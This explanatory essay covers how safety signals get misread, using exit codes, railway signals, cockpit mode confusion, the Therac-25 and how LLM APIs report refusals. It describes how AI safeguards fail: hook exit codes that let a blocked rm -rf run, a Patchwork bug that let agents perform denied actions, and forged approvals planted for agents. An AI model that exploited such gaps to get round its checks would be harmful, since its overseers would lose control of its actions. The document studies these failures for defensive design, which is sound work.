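# Ambiguous Safety Signals and How People and Software Agents Misread Them

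## What a safety signal says, and two ways to misread it

A safety signal is the code, field, word, sound or lamp that conveys the result of a safety check to whoever acts next. A virus scanner returns a number when it finishes, a content filter fills in a field of its reply, and a railway signal lights a red or green lamp. The reader, who may be a train driver, a mail program or an AI system, has to decide what to do based on the signal, and can choose the wrong action even when the check's result is correct. This problem is old on railways but newer in software where language models run commands and read the results themselves.

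A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, can try to keep it from deleting folders by attaching a *hook*, for example a script that inspects each command before the assistant runs it. Suppose the assistant proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which erases a folder and everything inside it. The script finds `rm -rf`, prints "Blocked: destructive command" as an error message and exits with code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to report failure. If no other permission rule stops the command, the folder is still deleted. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that blocks a command through its exit code must use 2. Code 1 is normally treated as a fault in the script, and the command goes ahead. The user sees the notice "Failed with non-blocking status code", followed by the first line of the script's error message, so the word "Blocked" appears on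 the screen even though the command ran.

### From check to action

The script is the check, the number 1 is its signal, Claude Code is the reader and the deletion is the action. Other systems have the same chain with different parts.

The number in the example is an exit code, which a program returns to the program that started it when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means something went wrong. Web services include a three-digit HTTP status code in every reply. A code of 200 means the server handled the request, and codes in the 400s and 500s mean something went wrong. The status code gives the delivery status, which is whether the request arrived and the service processed it. It doesn't necessarily give the verdict, which is what the check decided. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes replies that have a status of 200 even though a safety filter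 declined the request. The verdict in those replies is in a field of JSON, a plain-text format that stores values under names, as in `"stop_reason": "refusal"`.

A tool call is a structured request by a language model to run a command, read a file or query a service. An agent is a language model that makes such calls in a loop and reads each result before choosing the next call. The model cannot run anything itself, so a program called the harness carries out the calls and returns the results. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. A safety signal in such a system can therefore have two readers. When the script exits with code 2, the harness reads the code and stops the call, and the model then reads the script's message as the tool's error. Either reader can misread the signal even when the other reads it correctly.

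### Four states

A check can leave an action in one of four states:

- *Permitted*: the check ran and found nothing against the action.
- *Blocked*: the check ran and decided against it.
- *Check failed*: the check started but crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable.
- *Not checked*: the check never looked, perhaps because someone misspelt its path or because a file was too big for it.

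A failed check and an absent one both leave the system without a verdict, so it needs a rule for whether to fail open, letting the action proceed, or fail closed, stopping it. Failed and absent checks still need separate names, because a check that crashed may work if retried, while one with a misspelt path won't run until somebody corrects the path.

Few interfaces distinguish all four. The table compares Claude Code's hooks with two file scanners, the command-line scanner documented in ClamAV's *clamscan(1)* and the scanning service whose codes appear in OPSWAT's *Description of Scan Result Codes*. A scanner only reports an infection, and another program does the blocking, so the table puts "infected" in the row for blocked.

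| State | Claude Code hook | ClamAV | OPSWAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | `allow` in a JSON field | exit code 0 | 0, "No Threats Found" |
| Blocked | exit code 2, or `deny` in a JSON field | exit code 1 | 1, "Infected/Known" |
| Check failed | any other exit code, without valid JSON | exit code 2 | 3, "Failed To Scan" |
| Not checked | a code such as 127 if the script's path is wrong; no signal if no rule triggers the script | the word "OK" if the file exceeds the size limit | 3 if the service includes no scanning engine |

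A Claude Code hook script can also exit with 0 and print nothing, a case the table leaves out. The script has then made no decision, so the ordinary permission rules apply. As Anthropic puts it, "staying silent doesn't approve it". A programmer who reads this result as approval is treating the lack of an objection as consent.

ClamAV's "OK" is the entry to worry about, because the scanner stops at its size limit and still marks the file as it would a clean one. The program's built-in help, in a version that Snyder revised in *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation*, states more plainly that larger files "will be skipped and assumed clean". The manual gives conflicting figures for the limits. Its opening note lists 25 megabytes for a file and 100 for a whole scan, while its list of options gives 100 and 400.

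### When a signal is ambiguous

A safety signal is ambiguous in either of two cases. An *overloaded signal* stands for two or more states that call for different actions. In a *convention mismatch*, the signal is clear to its sender, but the reader interprets it by a different rule.

The difference matters because changing the reader's rule can fix a convention mismatch but not an overloaded signal. Let *e* be the sender's rule for turning a state into a signal, *d* the reader's rule for turning a signal into an action, and *r*(*s*) the correct action in state *s*. The reader acts correctly in state *s* when *d*(*e*(*s*)) = *r*(*s*). A signal is overloaded when there are states *s* and *t* with *e*(*s*) = *e*(*t*) but *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*t*). Any rule the reader adopts gives the same action in both states, so it is wrong in at least one of them. In a convention mismatch, *e* gives different signals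 to states that call for different actions, so some rule *d* would be correct every time, but the reader is using a different one.

The reader can fix a mismatch by learning the sender's rule, or the sender can fix it by adopting the reader's. A reader cannot fix an overloaded signal, however careful they are, and can only choose which kind of error to risk or look for a second source of information. ClamAV provides such a source through an option that reports an oversized file as "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded FOUND". With this option on, "OK" no longer covers oversized files, but the manual warns that this "FOUND" does not imply infection, so a mail program that searches the output only for "FOUND" cannot tell an oversized file from an infected one.

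Two states can safely share a signal if they call for the same action. OPSWAT's code 0 covers both a file without threats and an empty file, and for most purposes a program can let either through. The shared code is a problem, though, if the file is empty because its upload was interrupted and the program needs the contents. Similarly, a system that always fails closed needs only two signals, "permitted" and everything else, to decide whether to proceed, but anyone repairing it will want more detail.

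Convention mismatches happen easily because programs use the same small numbers to mean different things. ClamAV returns 1 when it finds a virus. According to WithSecure's *On-demand scanner (fsav) exit codes*, fsav returns 1 for a fatal error and 3 for a virus. If a script quarantines files on a 1 and lets the rest through, switching from ClamAV to fsav would cause it to deliver infected files.

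The deleted folder in the opening example is also the result of a mismatch. The programmer followed Unix custom, while the harness behaved as documented. The harness's rule has some merit, because a script that crashes may also exit with 1, and a separate number for vetoes distinguishes a deliberate block from an accident. But the rule misleads people who assume the older custom, and Anthropic's documentation warns about this.

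The same thing has happened with JSON instead of numbers. Patchwork, a tool that enforces rules on what AI agents may do, returned its denials to Claude Code in the wrong JSON format, so the agent carried out actions that Patchwork's log listed as denied. According to Patchwork (2026), this affected every denial it had issued before a tool call since its hook system was introduced, including refusals to open credential files and the denials meant to make Patchwork fail closed after an internal error.

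People also decode signals by the wrong rule. RSSB's *Collision at Loversall Carr Junction*, from the British rail industry's safety body, describes how one train ran into another at 28 mph after its driver had met two flashing yellow signals, then a steady yellow and then a red. Flashing yellow means that the route ahead diverges at a junction and has a lower speed. The official investigators thought there had been some confusion about its meaning, but that can only partly explain the collision, because no reading of a flashing yellow permits a driver to pass the red.

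### Which way the error runs

A reader who mistakes a block for a success lets through an action that the check had stopped. Mistaking a success for a block leads the reader to give up on an allowed action, repeat one already done, or look for a way around an obstacle that does not exist.

Railway engineers have long sorted equipment failures by direction in this way. The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary entry *wrong-side failure* (Electropedia, 2017) defines the term as a failure that results in "a less restrictive condition for the movement of traffic than is appropriate", such as a signal that shows green when it should show red. In a right-side failure, the equipment is more restrictive than necessary, as when a broken circuit turns a signal red on an empty line. Although the terms describe equipment, the same distinction applies to readers' mistakes. Reading a block as a success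 is a wrong-side error, and reading a success as a block is a right-side error.

The two errors differ greatly in the harm they cause. A false red usually delays trains by some minutes. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a wiring fault kept a signal from showing red when it should have, and 35 people died in the resulting collision. Britain overhauled its rules for designing and testing signalling in response, but its Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) has since investigated six incidents in which someone misapplied them.

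How much harm a wrong-side error does depends on whether other safeguards are in place. ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023), from the European Union's railway agency, calls a wrong-side failure *protected* when another part of the signalling system still provides an acceptable level of protection, and *unprotected* when no other part does. The same distinction applies to the deleted folder. If Claude Code's ordinary permission rules would have prompted the user before running `rm -rf`, misreading the veto does little harm. If the user has turned those prompts off, no other safeguard remains to prevent the deletion.

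The right-side error is less harmful, but it can still cause harm. Electropedia's *right-side failure* (2017) defines it as a failure that "cannot result in any hazard" to railway traffic, and ERA more modestly defines it as one that leaves the normal level of protection intact. ERA's wording is safer to borrow. When signals stick at red, staff have to move trains by spoken permission, without the equipment that would have caught a mistake. In software, stopping can itself be a problem, because a half-finished database change may not be safe in the way a halted train usually is.

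### Errors of other kinds

A safety check can lead to a bad outcome even when people and programs read its signal correctly, because the check itself may be wrong. Anthropic notes that its filter against cyber harm can also decline benign security work. If a program correctly identifies such a refusal, clearer wording would not change the outcome.

A reader may also understand a block and carry on anyway. From outside, this can be hard to tell from a misreading, though it needs a different repair. In a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Hooks returning deny do not seem to block tool execution*, a user described a script that returned "deny" but did not seem to stop the agent from reading files, and asked whether such decisions were "advisory rather than enforced". If they were advisory, the editor had read the signal correctly and disregarded it. If the editor required the answer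 in some other form, it had misread the signal.

A safety signal can also be forged. Someone may plant a fake approval from the security check in a web page, hoping an agent will believe it and trust a download. An agent that believes it is wrong about who sent the message, and the remedy is proof of origin. For this purpose, European train control uses a message authentication code, which ERA defines as providing "data origin authentication and data integrity".

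### Two borderline cases

On 26 October 2022 a train travelling at 100 mph between Derby and Chesterfield passed a green signal, found the next one red and overran it by about 760 metres. About 17 minutes later the following train passed the same signal, now showing yellow, at about 20 mph. Its driver saw tail lights ahead and stopped 75 metres short of them. RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023) traced both events to engineering work the night before that had crossed the wires for the red and yellow lamps. The first driver got a red where a yellow was due, which is an error on the safe side, but the second got a yellow where a red was due, which is dangerous. The false red had also helped to put a stationary train in the second train's path.

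Neither driver misread anything. Yet in the notation above the case looks just like a convention mismatch, because the states remain distinct and the reader's rule no longer fits the code. A corrupted signal differs from a mismatch in that the reader receives a signal other than the one the sender sent. Patchwork transmitted exactly the JSON that its developers had written, and the harness interpreted it by another rule, so that case is a mismatch. At South Wingfield the signalling system called for one lamp and another lit up, so the signal was corrupted, and the wiring is the place to look for the fault.

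The collision at Redcar, in the north-east of England, is harder to classify. On 1 May 2024 a signaller opened a level crossing to let road traffic through, forgot about it, and some minutes later tried to give an approaching train a green signal. The interlocking, the mechanism that prevents conflicting settings, detected the open crossing and held the signal at red. A red lamp on the signaller's panel should have shown that the signal was red, but its bulb had failed, so the panel showed nothing. The signaller concluded that the equipment was faulty, asked the train driver what the signal was showing, was told it was red, and authorised the driver to pass it. The train hit a car at 23 mph and broke several of the car driver's ribs.

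The blank panel was an overloaded signal, since it could mean a dead bulb or a fault in the signal itself. The signaller correctly understood from the driver that the signal was red, but was mistaken about why. A red can mean that the interlocking has found a danger or that equipment has broken. A driver doesn't need to know which, because both call for stopping, but a signaller does, because a signaller can send a train past a red. The red was therefore overloaded for the signaller but not for the driver. The signaller's belief that the crossing was closed also fits the definition of mode confusion, in which a person's idea of a system's state differs from its actual state and the system's behaviour surprises them.

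RAIB (2025) said only that a working red lamp might have made the signaller realise what the interlocking was doing. It also found fault with the train's speed and the lack of equipment to start the road lights automatically. Part of the case was a skipped check rather than a misreading. The railway's rule book required the signaller to make sure that the gates were closed before authorising any train past a red signal, whatever the reason it was red, and the signaller did not check.

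## Mode confusion: when people misjudge what an indicator means

The signaller at Redcar wrongly believed the crossing was closed when they misread a blank lamp. The notation above leaves out this kind of error because it gives the person reading the signal a fixed rule for turning it into an action. People usually act on both the signal and their existing beliefs about the system, so even a clear signal can lead to the wrong action when those beliefs are false.

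### From photocopiers to cockpits

Some of the early research on mode confusion concerned office machines. For *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), the psychologist Donald Norman watched people use a photocopier and sorted their errors by type. One type was the mode error, in which a person acts as if a machine were in one mode when it is in another. A mode is a setting that changes what the machine does with the same input, or what the same display means. Norman classed mode errors as slips, in which someone has a sensible aim but does the wrong thing. One of his examples was an aircrew pressurising a refuelling system while its probe was extended. His 1983 design rules, listed in *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, therefore ask for feedback that shows the system's state clearly and unambiguously.

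Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1993) found this account too narrow for airliners. They pointed out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that earlier research mostly dealt with word processors and similar devices, which change mode only when the user does something. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that can steer the aircraft along a programmed route, also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot who loses track of these changes can make an error by doing nothing. Pilots therefore need *mode awareness*, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

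Sarter and Woods illustrated the danger of mode confusion with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. If a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the autopilot went into a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed altitude limits. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the target, so he had no reason to watch for a mode change. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

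Another A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the crew probably confused two ways of setting a descent. They wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated their setting as 3,300 feet per minute. In *The States and Modes debate*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2026) credits Woods and Sarter's analysis of the A320's autopilot with introducing the term "mode confusion".

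### Comparing the machine with the pilot's idea of it

The computer scientist John Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, made mode confusion something a program can search for. He describes both the machine and the operator's idea of it as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for how each event changes the state. A program then tries every possible sequence of events on both descriptions and reports any point where they differ.

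One example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot's *capture* function, which ends a climb at the chosen altitude. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a level-off mode and disarmed capture, because the new mode would end the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into a climb mode with capture still disarmed, so nothing would end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm", but capture had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

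Rushby assumes that pilots who arm altitude capture expect it to stay in effect until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or they cancel it. The table follows his simplified version of the autopilot.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | climb | yes | yes | yes |
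| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | level-off | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot adjusts rate of climb | climb | no | no | yes |

The two descriptions agree as long as the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in level-off mode. In the last row, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off but neither condition holds, so the descriptions disagree. Rushby's program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. A small window in the cockpit did show the change by going from "ALT" to blank, but nobody could have read it in the tenth of a second before the captain's adjustment.

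The search is also useful for checking repairs. Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. When Rushby modelled this repair and ran the search, he found that pressing the altitude-hold button would disarm capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he corrected that, he found that a pilot would expect a second press of the capture button during the level-off to stop the manoeuvre, but it would not. One more change removed the last mismatch between the modelled design and the pilot's expectations. Rushby claims only that such a search finds problems a careful reading can miss, not that his model matches the real autopilot.

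Bredereke and Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, added the user's senses to the comparison. They had first proposed a formal definition in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), and the 2004 version refines it. Let *P* be the machine's safety-relevant behaviour as the user perceives it, and *M* the behaviour the user expects to perceive. A *trace* is a sequence of events that can occur, and a *failure* is a trace paired with a set of events that may not happen after it. There is no mode confusion if

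traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*M*).

Bredereke and Lankenau's condition is that the machine never does anything the user has ruled out and never fails to do anything the user is counting on. The user can also allow for behavior that never occurs. A pilot who knows that the autopilot might do either of two things, and is ready for both, will not be surprised by either. Rushby's test is stricter and requires the description of the machine to match the description of the user's expectations exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau's version seems closer to the ordinary meaning of surprise, but they acknowledge that keeping several possibilities in mind can quickly exceed what a person can manage.

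Their small worked example shows that an operator can be confused about what a machine is doing before seeing anything surprising. The machine has four states, but the user's mental model of it has only three. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the machine's outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth.

They also sort mode confusions by cause. The user may be wrong about how the machine works, may simplify their knowledge of it and leave out something that matters for safety, may miss an event, or may know and observe everything necessary but lose track of it.

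The formal approach has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody can observe an operator's mental model directly. Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting one "notoriously difficult and expensive", because people learn, forget and simplify as they work. Rushby instead uses a plausible model, drawn for instance from training materials, and looks for designs that would mislead anyone who held it. The second weakness is that the approach does not explain why an operator misses something. Rushby says that it does not address excessive demands on attention, and Hourizi and Johnson argued that poor perception is the real problem and mode confusion only its result. Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their classification already includes failures of observation, but it does not show how often those failures happen. Measuring that takes experiments with pilots.

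The meaning of "mode" is still disputed. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode as a state in a description that keeps only what matters for safety, so two states that differ by a few degrees of steering may belong to one mode. More than twenty years later, Chambers (2026) complained in *The States and Modes debate* that INCOSE, the international body for systems engineers, distinguishes states from modes without rigorously defining the difference.

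### What pilots knew and what they noticed

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did and said.

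Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still in control and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, though three of them recognised the omission when asked about it directly. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one was following what he thought was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

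The pilots also had trouble predicting what the automation would show them. Only five could name both main indications that the automatic throttle produces during take-off. Seven pilots, five of them trainees, at some point entered a new target without switching on a mode that would act on it. They took the computer's acceptance of the target to mean that the aircraft would follow it. Sarter and Woods report that such pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

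During the final approach, the observer cut the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator and the steering bars then disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing an indication, which they call "cueing by absence", may be a poor way to announce a fault. In a fatal example, the stall warning on Air France flight 447 stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

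These results are probably better evidence of what pilots know than of how often they would crash. The pilots answered verbally about the abandoned take-off, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand just in case. The sample was a small group of volunteers, the researchers did not time how long pilots took to notice the lost glideslope, and in service a second pilot might have caught some of the errors. Still, the experienced pilots had trouble as well as the trainees, and some were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, with one commenting after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this."

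A later study, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), tried to distinguish failing to look at an indicator from failing to understand it. A team that included Sarter tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour in a simulator. At three points the researchers falsified the mode display to see whether the pilots would notice. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode display, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode display without working out what it implied for the aircraft. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman conclude more generally that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it, and that people can also know things they have not looked at.

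### Three accidents

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. Norman, drawing on an analysis in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, explains that the lamp monitored the control signal sent to the valve, not the valve itself. The lamp was therefore an overloaded signal, since it looked the same whether the valve had closed or had only received the command to close.

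The operators had other sources of information, but these were hard to use. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which could have revealed the problem, but the operators already knew of a slight leak that would explain the heat. A pressure gauge on the drain tank might have changed their minds, but it was behind a seven-foot-high panel. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

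The lamp was only one cause of the accident. Maintenance workers had left two valves closed in the backup water supply, and large tags on the panel made this hard to see. The operators also turned off emergency pumps that had started automatically, following instructions meant to protect the equipment in other situations. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found fault with the control room, the operators' training, their procedures and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

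The Boeing 737 operating Helios Airways flight 522 used the same horn to warn of incorrect take-off settings on the ground and of dangerously thin cabin air in flight. On 14 August 2005, it took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. The horn sounded at about 12,000 feet. According to the 2006 report by Greece's air accident investigation board, the crew took it for the take-off warning and later lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel near Athens, and all 121 people on board died.

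The same horn signalled two dangers, but the take-off warning works only on the ground, so a pilot who heard the horn in the air had enough information to work out which danger it meant. The design relied on the crew to remember that the horn's meaning depended on the mode, at the moment when a mistake was most dangerous. A separate sound or a labelled warning light would have removed that step.

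Engineers had left the pressurisation system in manual after a test earlier that day, and the crew had missed the setting in three successive checks before the horn sounded. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, which may be why the crew did not correct their first interpretation after later warnings. The investigators criticised the airline's safety management, the Cypriot regulator and the manufacturer's response to earlier pressurisation incidents.

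The third case involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation the operator had was that this was a "dose input 2" error. An employee of the manufacturer later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

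The code was cryptic, and it covered two possibilities that call for opposite actions. The dose display also misled the operator by showing a dose much lower than prescribed. The operator, who was used to frequent harmless malfunctions, pressed the "P" key to proceed, and the machine delivered a second overdose. The patient died about five months later. The machine let operators continue with one keystroke up to five times before it required a full reset, even though a stop like this should have prompted an investigation.

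A clearer message might have prevented the second overdose but not the first. A software fault, which appeared when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly, had caused the machine to fire the beam in the wrong configuration. The machine also lacked the independent hardware safeguards of an earlier model. The treatment room's camera and intercom were not working that day, so the operator could not see or hear that the patient was in pain.

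In all three cases, people made a wrong-side error by treating a dangerous state as harmless. The cases differ in which of Bredereke and Lankenau's causes applies. The operators at Three Mile Island could not observe the valve, the Helios crew lost track of what the horn meant in flight, and the operator in Tyler had never learned how to interpret the code.

### Whether the concept applies to agents

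Mode confusion concerns a person's beliefs, so the concept does not automatically apply to a language-model agent. It applies only if the agent has something that works like a model of the system's state, that model can go out of date, and a better indicator can correct it.

The first premise is easier to accept if a model is judged by its predictions. Bredereke and Lankenau describe the user's model entirely in terms of the events it leads the user to expect. By that standard, an agent that runs a command to create a folder and then starts moving files into it is acting on a model in which the folder exists. There is also some evidence from inside language models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. They found that its internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces, and when they altered that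 encoding, the moves it predicted changed to match.

However, a company's file server is very different from a board game with fixed rules. An agent might also move the files because that is the usual next step after creating a folder, whatever the first command returned. One of Sarter and Woods's pilots handled the abandoned take-off correctly in much the same way, by following a procedure without understanding it. To distinguish a habit from a false belief, a tester can change the state of the system, report the change to the agent and see whether its next action changes. If it does not, the agent is acting out of habit, and "mode confusion" is the wrong name for the problem.

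The second premise is the least doubtful. Suppose an agent lists the files in a folder and a colleague then deletes one. The old listing stays in the agent's *context*, the text the model receives at each step, and nothing in the listing shows that it is out of date. Modes in the strict sense can also change. If a user turns off permission prompts halfway through a session, a command that would have waited for approval before now runs at once. An agent can also be wrong about the system's state from the start, as in the 2025 Gemini CLI incident, when a programming agent moved files into a folder that did not exist.

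One of Rushby's experiments is a useful comparison for the third premise. He gave his simulated pilot a bad memory by adding a rule that could at any time flip the pilot's belief about capture. As expected, the program then found many disagreements. Next he added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot could still be wrong between actions, but no longer after acting, which is when a false expectation matters. A harness could help an agent in the same way by checking the relevant state before each action and adding the result to the context.

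Rushby's light worked in a setting where it always showed the true state and the pilot always read it correctly. The lamp at Three Mile Island did not always show the true state, and a harness would have the same defect if it reported that it had sent a command when the agent needed to know what the command had done. Some of the 747 pilots looked at the mode display without understanding it. A better indicator can therefore correct an agent only if it reports the state itself and the agent interprets it correctly.

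A sceptic could object that the comparison with pilots is mistaken. A pilot forms a belief and holds it for minutes or hours, while a language model receives its context again at every step and has no separate memory that could drift from the record. On this view, an agent that does the wrong thing has misread the text in its context, and calling this mode confusion adds nothing.

The objection is right about some of the human causes. An agent with the full record in its context is less likely to make lapses like a pilot's forgetting that he armed a function. The agent is also easier to correct in one respect, because the harness can add a line of text to its next step without having to get anyone to look at an indicator.

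But the agent is rereading a record of earlier signals, not checking the system itself. However often the operators at Three Mile Island looked at their lamp, it still indicated that the open valve was closed. The agent also has to rebuild its picture of the system each time it rereads. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that when people rebuild a mental model, they may start it in the wrong mode. An agent faces a similar task if a long transcript contains several reports about the same file and it has to work out which one still holds.

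The record also includes the agent's own statements. If the agent wrote "folder created" after a command that had failed, it rereads that sentence at every later step, alongside the error message that contradicts it. When a session grows long, some harnesses replace the older part of the transcript with a summary, which may keep the sentence but omit the error message. If that happens, nothing in the agent's transcript shows that the folder is missing.

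## A request that was handled is not a request that was allowed

An HTTP status of 200 can mislead in the same way as the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the signal to close a valve had been sent. The status shows only that the server handled the request, so a program that treats it as permission will mistake a block returned with a 200 for a success.

Programs use language models through an API, a set of rules for writing requests to a service and reading its replies. Providers report blocks in different ways, and some use more than one.

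### Where each provider puts the verdict

Anthropic screens requests to its newer Claude models with classifiers, programs that sort text by the kind of harm it might enable. If a classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, the reply has an empty `content` list, along with the 200 status and `refusal` stop reason described earlier. The `stop_details` field usually names the policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`. Anthropic advises developers to check for the refusal itself rather than rely on the category or explanation, because both can be missing.

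A program can't reliably tell whether Claude refused a request by checking whether the reply is empty. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns nothing with the stop reason `end_turn`, which means it finished normally. A refusal can also come partway through an answer, when a classifier intervenes and the program may already have several sentences. Anthropic says programs should discard this partial text.

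Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists two other forms of refusal. A request that fails input or copyright validation gets a status of 400, and Claude may also decline in ordinary prose, which a program has to interpret to recognise the refusal. The labels can also be misleading. When a program submits requests as a batch, a refused one comes back marked `succeeded`. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, so programs need to check `stop_details` as well.

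According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the Azure OpenAI service returns a status of 400 and the error code `content_filter` when it blocks a prompt. If the prompt passes but the filter blocks the model's answer, the status is 200 and the verdict is in `finish_reason`. The reply then usually contains no text, though a long answer may come back in part. If a program requests several answers at once, a single reply may contain both finished and blocked ones.

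When its content filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the model's unfiltered text with a status of 200 and an ordinary finish reason. The only sign is an error in `content_filter_results` with the message "The contents are not filtered". Another version of Microsoft's documentation calls this field `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A program that looks under the wrong name finds nothing and may treat the text as having passed, because Microsoft describes replies that pass the filter as having no moderation details.

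Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, lets customers set up filters called guardrails. When a guardrail blocks a request, Bedrock returns a message the customer wrote in advance, placing it where the model's answer would normally be. The example in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* is "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The response labels this sentence as coming from the assistant, although the model generated no text. A separate field, `"stopReason": "guardrail_intervened"`, shows that the guardrail intervened.

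That stop reason is an overloaded signal. A guardrail can also mask personal details, for example by replacing a name with `{NAME}`, which produces a usable answer with the same stop reason as a block. To tell the two apart reliably, a program must turn on a detailed trace of what the guardrail did. The trace includes the original names and addresses, so AWS warns customers not to log it with ordinary replies. Guardrails set up this way also don't inspect the arguments of a model's tool calls or the results that come back, so the absence of an intervention there means they weren't checked.

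Google has two interfaces for its Gemini models. In the older one, `generateContent`, Google says a blocked prompt produces a reply with a `blockReason` and no candidate answers. If a filter blocks the answer instead, the reply has a `finishReason` such as `SAFETY`, and the filter removes the text, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Google has since made the newer one, the Interactions API, the default, but the older one still works, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. Google's *Safety settings* says that in the newer interface, a blocked prompt or answer instead makes the request fail with a status of 400.

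| Reply | HTTP status | Where the verdict sits | What the text field holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: classifier refusal | 200 | `stop_reason` | nothing, or part of an answer |
| Azure OpenAI: blocked prompt | 400 | error code | no text field |
| Azure OpenAI: blocked answer | 200 | `finish_reason` | usually nothing |
| Azure OpenAI: filter unavailable | 200 | no verdict, but an error in `content_filter_results` | the unfiltered answer |
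| Bedrock: blocked | 200 | `stopReason` | the customer's preset message |
| Bedrock: masked | 200 | `stopReason`, with details in the trace | the answer with placeholders |
| Gemini `generateContent`: blocked prompt | 200 | `promptFeedback.blockReason` | no text field |
| Gemini `generateContent`: blocked answer | 200 | `finishReason` | nothing |
| Gemini Interactions API: either blocked | 400 | error code | no text field |

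The status 200 is ambiguous on its own because it covers permitted, blocked and unchecked text. A program that also reads the other fields in the reply can tell most of these cases apart.

### A client that checks only the status

Suppose a company uses a model to look for security faults in new code. The company asks only for a list of faults, so an empty answer means the model found none. A short Python client sends the request and passes the answer to a second program, the release gate.

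```python
reply = requests.post(url, headers=headers, json=request)
if reply.status_code == 200:
    release_gate(answer_text(reply.json()))
else:
    alert_staff(reply.status_code)
```

The function `answer_text` finds the text wherever the provider puts it and returns an empty string if there is none. If the gate receives an empty string, it approves the code. Otherwise, it sends the code back to the programmers with the list.

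If a Claude classifier refuses the request before any output, the gate receives an empty string and approves the code. The same happens when Azure blocks an answer and returns no text, and when `generateContent` blocks either the prompt or the answer. The gate treats the empty string as a clean report, although nobody has established that the code is safe. This wrong-side error is plausible because Anthropic's filter can refuse harmless requests about security work.

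A refusal partway through an answer is harder to spot. If the client collects the text as it arrives, the gate may receive only the first two of five faults. The gate correctly sends the code back, but the programmers may fix those two and believe they have fixed everything.

With Bedrock, the gate receives the preset apology. Because the text is not empty, the gate treats the apology as a list of faults and sends the code back. This error is on the safe side, and the programmers will probably notice it. If the gate instead rejected code only when the text contained the word "critical", it would approve the code after receiving the apology.

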